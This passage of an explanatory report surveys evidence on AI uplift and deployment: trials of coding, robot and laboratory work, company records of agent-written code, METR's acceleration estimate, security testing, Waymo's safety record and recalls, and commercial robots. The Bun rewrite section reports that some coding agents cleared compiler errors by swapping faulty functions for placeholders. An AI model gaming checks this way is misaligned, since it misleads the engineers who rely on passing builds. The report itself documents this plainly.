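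Beginners with the AI agent produced code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood less of it. That may matter little in a class project, but it is a problem in a system that someone must repair when the AI fails. A trial that measures only how long people take to get code working will not detect this difference in understanding.

### Programming a robot dog

In robotics, the best-known trial is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program the team had written, and finally with no human steering.

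The Claude team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some incorrect online claims, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers.

The team without Claude was faster at two tasks, writing a control program and tracking the robot's position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects, but its control program was easier to use because it showed live video. The Claude team also told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

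The result is weak evidence for the exact size of the uplift. With only one team on each side, the Claude team would have had an even chance of being faster if Claude made no difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed the other team more than it would slow people who had never relied on it. The hint helped the team without Claude, which made the measured uplift smaller.

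Ten months later, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the programming by itself. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran it three times on the tasks that did not require a handheld controller. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The table gives the total time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed, and how much code each wrote in the experiment.

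| | Time for four shared tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 min | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 min | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 1,045 |

Anthropic compared the model with two teams from the year before instead of running a new randomised trial, and by then the company knew much more about the tasks. Still, such differences are unlikely to explain a nineteenfold advantage over the faster team.

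The model had much more trouble with the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting each push. Neither team had managed to program the robot to do it on its own. A researcher with more robotics experience later did, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it too with more time and better supporting software.

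### Novices at the laboratory bench

Biology is a sharper test of whether good advice leads to good physical work. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38% on a set of difficult, open-ended written questions about biology. Models first beat them in early 2024 and later exceeded their score by up to 60%. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for laboratory work, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval: 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of people succeeded without AI, that odds ratio would mean about 54% succeeded with it.

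Until recently, few published trials had tested whether AI helps people with hands-on laboratory work, and those were short or had ten participants at most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without a teacher in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together represented the stages of producing a virus in a laboratory, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

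The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times, so the result does not show that AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

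The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The overall difference corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8, far below the 4.7 in the study of written plans, though the two studies used different tasks and models.

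Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI were further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped them start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

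### What tacit skill adds

One explanation for the gap between written tests and bench work is that bench work relies on tacit skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People learn these skills by practice and demonstration and find them hard to put into words. A novice with correct instructions can still handle the material badly or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows movements that text can only describe.

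Tacit skill cannot be the whole explanation. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on such skill, but more than half of the people without AI succeeded. In another task, which required analysing genetic sequences, the information itself was at fault, as the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Novices were unlikely to notice these errors because they did not know what a correct answer looked like. The specialists who write test questions can recognise a correct answer, so a model may be more useful to them than to a beginner with the same problem. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for advice.

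### How quickly the trials date

The most consistent result across the trials, found in all three fields, is that AI helped most when people lacked information they needed to get started, such as how to connect to an unfamiliar robot. It helped less when developers already knew their code or when people's remaining difficulty was the physical work itself. The evidence for this pattern is still thin because the trials differ in almost every other respect.

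None of the completed trials with a group working without AI tested the models of late 2026. The models in METR's first trial were already old when the next one began, and within a year of measuring how much Claude helped people, Project Fetch was timing Claude alone. The bench trial ended in August 2025, and the paper on it appeared in February 2026. The paper cautions against using the trial to estimate the worst that newer models could do, particularly with better supporting software or skilled users.

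Trial results about manual work may stay valid for longer than results about programming. A better model can correct its own code without the user's help, but in laboratory work it still depends on a novice to carry out its advice and report accurately what happened. Better advice from photographs or video could reduce that dependence, but measuring the reduction would require a new laboratory trial.

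## Records of AI doing software and research work inside companies

Companies that use AI agents every day can record things that tests and trials miss, such as which work people hand over, what it costs, how often someone has to step in and whether the result keeps working in a product. But the companies choose what to publish, and most of the figures here come from firms that sell the models.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code and research

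Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that, by its own count, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This share doesn't measure how hard the code was to write or who decided what to build, and engineers still direct and review the work. It may also depend on what one counts. In coverage of what appears to be the same earlier Anthropic paper, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share at 80%, while The Decoder put it at over 90%.

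The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress. According to the same filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level, but nobody estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast. The Next Web reports that human code review now slows the work, an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/8)).

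Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates productivity from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, work that produced nine times as much code was only about twice as fast. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

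Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Rodriguez, host of a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Claude as doing this work from end to end under human supervision. The increase is large enough that some of it is probably real, though models may rate the work of related models too highly. Staff told METR that research still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

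### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail and discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner.

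Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing took about two days, and none of the code worked at that point. Most of the remaining time was spent fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then failed tests.

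Some agents disrupted one another's work. Others removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders. Sumner watched for such problems and changed the agents' instructions rather than fixing the code by hand. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The project is poor evidence of what a less experienced person would get from the same model.

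GitHub's project was slower and more cautious. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in 128 pull requests while it kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The newsletter Engineer's Codex gives the project's cost and an estimate of the work it would have taken without AI in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026).

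| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human role | One engineer directed the agents and read much of the code | One engineer did most of the directing, backed by a team; people reviewed the changes |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

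Neither cost includes salaries. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions the headlines that credited GitHub's rewrite to one engineer and $120,000. The estimates of how much work each project would have taken without AI are also guesses, since nobody did either project both ways. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents, and Sumner says Bun's would never have happened. So the companies gained rewrites they would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving years of wages.

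This kind of work suits agents because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and an agent can check its work by running the same tests on both versions. Bun's tests make over a million separate checks, and they are written in TypeScript, so they work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. Agents can also translate many files in parallel. Once the tests were running on Bun's servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

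Tests catch errors only in the behavior they cover, and the new Bun had 19 known regressions, or things that had stopped working, which the team has since fixed. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the feature worked in the developers' version but failed in the users' version. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new Bun since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

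Agents do less well when there is no original to copy. Starting in May 2025, Microsoft spent ten months trying GitHub's coding agent on the main repository of .NET, its software platform. The agent submitted 878 pull requests and the team merged 535, according to a summary on daily.dev. The summary gives a success rate of 67.9%, which presumably leaves out requests that were still open. The rate was 84.7% for cleaning up and removing code but 54.5% for making code run faster, and the agent struggled with decisions about the software's overall structure. Improving the agent's written instructions raised its success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so inadequate instructions caused some of the early failures. These results are for older models, but they are more informative than a count of lines of code because the people responsible for the code judged the work.

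### Success by task length at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more than its rivals about how often agents succeed at everyday research work. It reports that in mid-August 2026 its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Agent-workdays measure running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrongly describes the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output per human day.

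To measure success, OpenAI had an AI system classify agent sessions, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. It left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. Planning what to research remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

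OpenAI updated these figures in November, and Google released a similar chart for a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from them that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and broken tools. Naam finds that 80% time horizons extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that charts like METR's are "badly misleading" about current abilities and future growth.

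The task lengths are not directly comparable, mainly because METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know their own systems. Dividing the 33-fold gap by the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code reduces it to roughly two- to sevenfold. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and argues that it can't explain the whole gap.

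Failures unrelated to task length also shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent is bound to fail one request in ten, regardless of length. It must then succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the 50% horizon would normally be five times as long as the 80% horizon, it would now be almost nine times as long. METR removes broken tasks from its collection, but companies can't avoid them in their daily work.

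The two sources are much closer at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR's horizon was about a working week, which is 10 to 20 times longer. Familiarity with the code could account for nearly all of that gap. But OpenAI's successes include tasks on which a person helped, so the gap for agents working alone must be wider.

Naam's argument about growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant difference in human times would not change the trend. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, which is evidence against Naam's argument. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, that is equivalent to the 50% horizon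 doubling every four months, close to METR's pace. This rough calculation ignores changes in which tasks researchers hand over, but it suggests that agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

The company data therefore support Naam's view of how dependable agents are today, but they are weaker evidence that progress is slow. They come from one company over a few months, and researchers who see agents improve may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that Claude's users also have less success with longer tasks, so this pattern is not limited to AI laboratories.

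### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

None of these records shows whether AI research as a whole has sped up. METR studied this question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

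METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The data include three models that Anthropic has not released.

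METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this share very uncertain and thinks other factors contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. On a simple reading of the 80% figure, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. These explanations can both be partly true, because spending also pays for staff, data and experiments.

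Employees' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and even a true twelvefold gain for one person would not necessarily speed up the whole company.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the speed-up lower, at about 1.4 times. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and his estimate allows for the one-off jump that he argues such runs usually bring. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were the public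 part of METR's evidence, not the main reason for its conclusion.

That reply is reasonable but leaves outsiders with little to check. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers are also unsure about it.

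Some acceleration is well supported, since even the lowest public estimates are above 1. The estimate of 2 depends much more on trust in METR. All the estimates rest mostly on work that is easy to check, so they may overstate progress on messier tasks. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at two years of progress in one year. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research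 group says* (2026). Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing that it has crossed the threshold.

### Defensive security work

In security work, engineers can check an agent's finding by trying to exploit the flaw. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their public code. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each, excluding the cost of the staff who checked the results. Some of the findings were already known or covered by other protections.

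One flaw would have let an outsider run code on a government project's automated build system by posting a specially written comment. The outsider might then have stolen access keys and altered the project. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws, critical or not.

The teams got the best results by giving models narrow jobs in a fixed sequence, which mattered more than the choice of model. In one team's system, six agents took turns examining and challenging each finding before a person checked it. Agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them, and each real flaw still had to go through the normal repair process.

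AISI found the same bottleneck when it spent two weeks testing a staging copy of its own cloud platform, with the same configuration and defences as the live system but no real users or data. Asking a model to review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings. Many of these were minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting them took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that source code review became the most labour-intensive method.

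Letting an agent probe the running system and having a security researcher steer the model both worked better. Each method uncovered a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* puts the model cost of finding it at under £150 and says routine review would probably have missed it. This attack took place on a system built for real work, unlike AISI's simulated attacks, although the agent began with a researcher's access.

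The exercise also gives some rare evidence about whether defenders would notice such an agent. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of its activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials.

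## Driverless cars and robots in commercial use

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers through large cities, and commercial warehouse robots pick thousands of kinds of goods. Records of this work cover far more hours than any laboratory trial, though mostly in settings the companies chose.

### Epoch AI's readiness ratings

For Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks. They took the best robot of any shape for each task and considered its reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new objects and places. Their five categories run from fragments of a task to routine commercial use:

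| Category | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
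| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task commercially in a limited area or role | Moving a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking and placing varied items, manoeuvring underwater |

Among physical tasks, AI is better at navigation than at handling objects. All three navigation tasks are in the top two categories, compared with one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects.

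The ratings are judgments, some based on indirect evidence. Rivière and Denain found no official reliability figures for underwater vehicles, but infer that the vehicles are well over 99% reliable because several organisations have used them for years. Years of sales show that customers find the vehicles worth buying, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate. The survey predates Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes, but the test's 56% success rate on three chores is compatible with the survey's ratings for laundry and tidying.

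### Picking goods, folding laundry and assembling furniture

Warehouse picking is the clearest success in manipulation. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, moves goods in and out of storage compartments at close to human speed, adjusting its grip to suit anything from a book to a bag of sweets. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Interviews are a poor way to tell whether a robot fails on ten items in every 1,000 or only one, but either rate is good enough here because a person can deal with the few items Vulcan can't handle. Amazon also makes the job easier by keeping people out of the robot's working area.

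Laundry folding works commercially when the items are all alike. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check. In a separate 24-hour run, it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Physical Intelligence's robots attempt a wider range of clothes and succeed less often, at 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. They have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But no company yet offers a robot that folds everything in an ordinary laundry basket, which is why Rivière and Denain rate the task as validated only in the laboratory.

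Furniture assembly is much further behind. Rivière and Denain's version of the task requires a robot to assemble IKEA furniture it has not trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. The closest attempt they found is a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that holds the planks of a simple shelf in position while a person does all the screwing. It can handle only one type of plank, and the last plank has special handles to help it grip. The robot has no meaningful success rate for assembling furniture because it does not attempt most of the steps.

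These differences explain why Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. With enough effort, developers can often train a robot to do one task. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Such training is worth the cost if the robot will repeat the task thousands of times. However, the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) points out that conventional automation already does most of the jobs for which this makes economic sense. In the remaining jobs, objects and surroundings keep changing, and a robot that can't transfer its skills needs new training after every change.

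In May 2026, a robot from the company Galbot was working in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, taking boxes off shelves and putting them in a chute at about 40 seconds per box. Although the job was simple, Galbot had to retrain the robot for every new product. A household robot with the same limitation would need retraining whenever its owner bought a different pan or duvet.

Rivière and Denain think speed matters less. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. That equals nearly seven hours of a person's work for a robot at a third of human speed, but only two hours for one at a tenth. Longer hours therefore make up for slowness only in the faster robots, though in homes the owner may not mind if a slow robot takes all afternoon to do the laundry.

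### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, have the strongest record of any autonomous machines that work among the public. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

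Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It includes every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways.

Waymo then makes two adjustments to the human rate. People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so it raises the rate to include them. Some parts of a city are also more dangerous than others, so it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo:

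reduction = 1 − 0.67/3.77 = 82%

Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so most of the difference would remain. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and it finds an 82% reduction in those as well.

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than expected from human drivers. This figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a few more crashes would noticeably change the percentage. Waymo does not give a separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

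The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the comparison does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. It also includes older cars with fewer safety features, but this seems to matter little. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo has not been able to adjust for time of day, and crashes are more frequent late at night.

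The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by raising the human rate, whereas IIHS removed Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, a rate 68% below the human one. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The check is not fully independent because IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage data, which only the company has.

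Results varied between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of crash and different periods, but the result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but this means very little because the sample is so small. Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate across the four cities, people would have had about two crashes over that distance.

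Together, the two analyses are good evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than average human driving on the city streets where it operates. The service includes people who remotely give the cars extra information in unusual situations. It has operated only on roads that Waymo mapped in advance, in cities with little snow. Neither analysis covers freeways, where Waymo's most serious recent failures occurred.

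### Closed lanes and California's freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones near Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles. Such a recall can be a software update that doesn't require taking the cars to a garage.

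NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better object recognition might fix the first fault but not the second, which concerns how the car should respond after recognising the zone.

Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while debris was cleared from the road. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles.

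On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued its service on city streets.

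On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered 11 times since 1 October. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three of those entries were on 9 November, three days after the company restricted where its cars could drive in order to avoid such closures. Waymo has no permanent fix yet and is keeping its driverless cars off freeways for now.

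The second recall followed a collision in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car had followed an officer's signal, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

Waymo says that none of the 11 lane entries caused a collision or injury, but 11 is too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a 28% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 3% chance of seeing none in 11. These failures are also compatible with the low crash rate on city streets, because crash statistics do not count near misses and 11 events are very few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. The failures matter because people work on foot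 in construction zones and because the fleet shares its software, so several cars can make the same mistake in the same place, as the three near Burlingame did.

Construction zones are difficult partly because Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps made in advance. When workers close a lane, the car must detect that the road no longer matches the map and interpret cones, temporary barriers and hand signals. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who thinks driverless cars are safer than human drivers overall but often "can't understand context".

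Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. It recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had passed stopped buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now examining whether the software update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place. In both cases, a fix for a known problem did not reliably work when the problem came up again on the road. Transfer is therefore difficult for driverless cars too, though they need it less often than a household robot would.

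### Scripted robots and the BMW pilot

About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported by Market Business News. Most of them repeat scripted motions. An arm on a car assembly line may weld the same joint thousands of times without having to recognise anything, because each part arrives in the same position. These robots are strong, fast and precise, but they are not evidence that AI can see what is in front of it and decide how to handle it. Rivière and Denain therefore leave them out of their survey. They also note that most of the million-plus robots in Amazon's warehouses have only limited autonomy.

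BMW piloted a more independent robot at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In 2025, Figure's humanoid Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. According to BMW Group, the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the company's targets for the robot. In each cycle, the robot had to load three parts to within five millimetres and finish within 84 seconds. Figure wanted all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. The article does not report how often the robot met these targets.

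At three parts per cycle, the published total of 90,000 parts works out to roughly 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time. That pace does not prove that the robot was too slow, because it may have spent much of the extra time waiting for the production line. A ten-hour shift at that pace has 240 cycles, so a 99% success rate would mean two or three faulty cycles per shift. The robot could then have avoided human intervention only by correcting its own mistakes.

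BMW says that movements the robot had learned in the laboratory worked in the factory sooner than expected. This is evidence that the movements transfer to a new place, but the task and the kinds of parts were the same. BMW had chosen the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new technology. It also added safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage. All About Industries reports that BMW's next project at the plant gives the newer Figure 03 a different job, putting parts in sequence.

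A success rate in commercial use depends on the setting as well as the robot. Vulcan's 99% and Helix 2.5's 56% would be hard to compare even if the robots did the same task, because Amazon built a workplace around its robot, while Figure sent its robots into homes that other people had arranged. Operators can also withdraw a machine from places where it does badly, as Waymo did on freeways, so that its later record covers only the easier places. Deployment does show that a machine can keep working for months in a given setting, including through wear and breakdowns that short trials miss. At BMW, for example, the forearm of Figure's robot failed more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

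### Remote help for 1X's home robot

The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home that costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. It planned the first US deliveries for 2026. At first, NEO will do only basic chores by itself. If it has not learned a task, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. 1X calls this Expert Mode and uses the sessions to train the robot, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

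In an early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was steering every movement, so the trial did not test NEO's own AI. It suggests that better AI would not solve every problem, since even a human operator was slow and clumsy with this body and these controls.

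Expert Mode makes future claims about NEO harder to interpret. If owners report that the robot does their laundry, it will matter how many minutes of human steering each load required. Frequent help would also be expensive for 1X, and some buyers may not want an employee to see inside their homes. 1X promises to blur people in the video, let owners mark rooms as off limits and change the colour of the robot's ear lights while someone is connected.

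### How to read robot demonstrations

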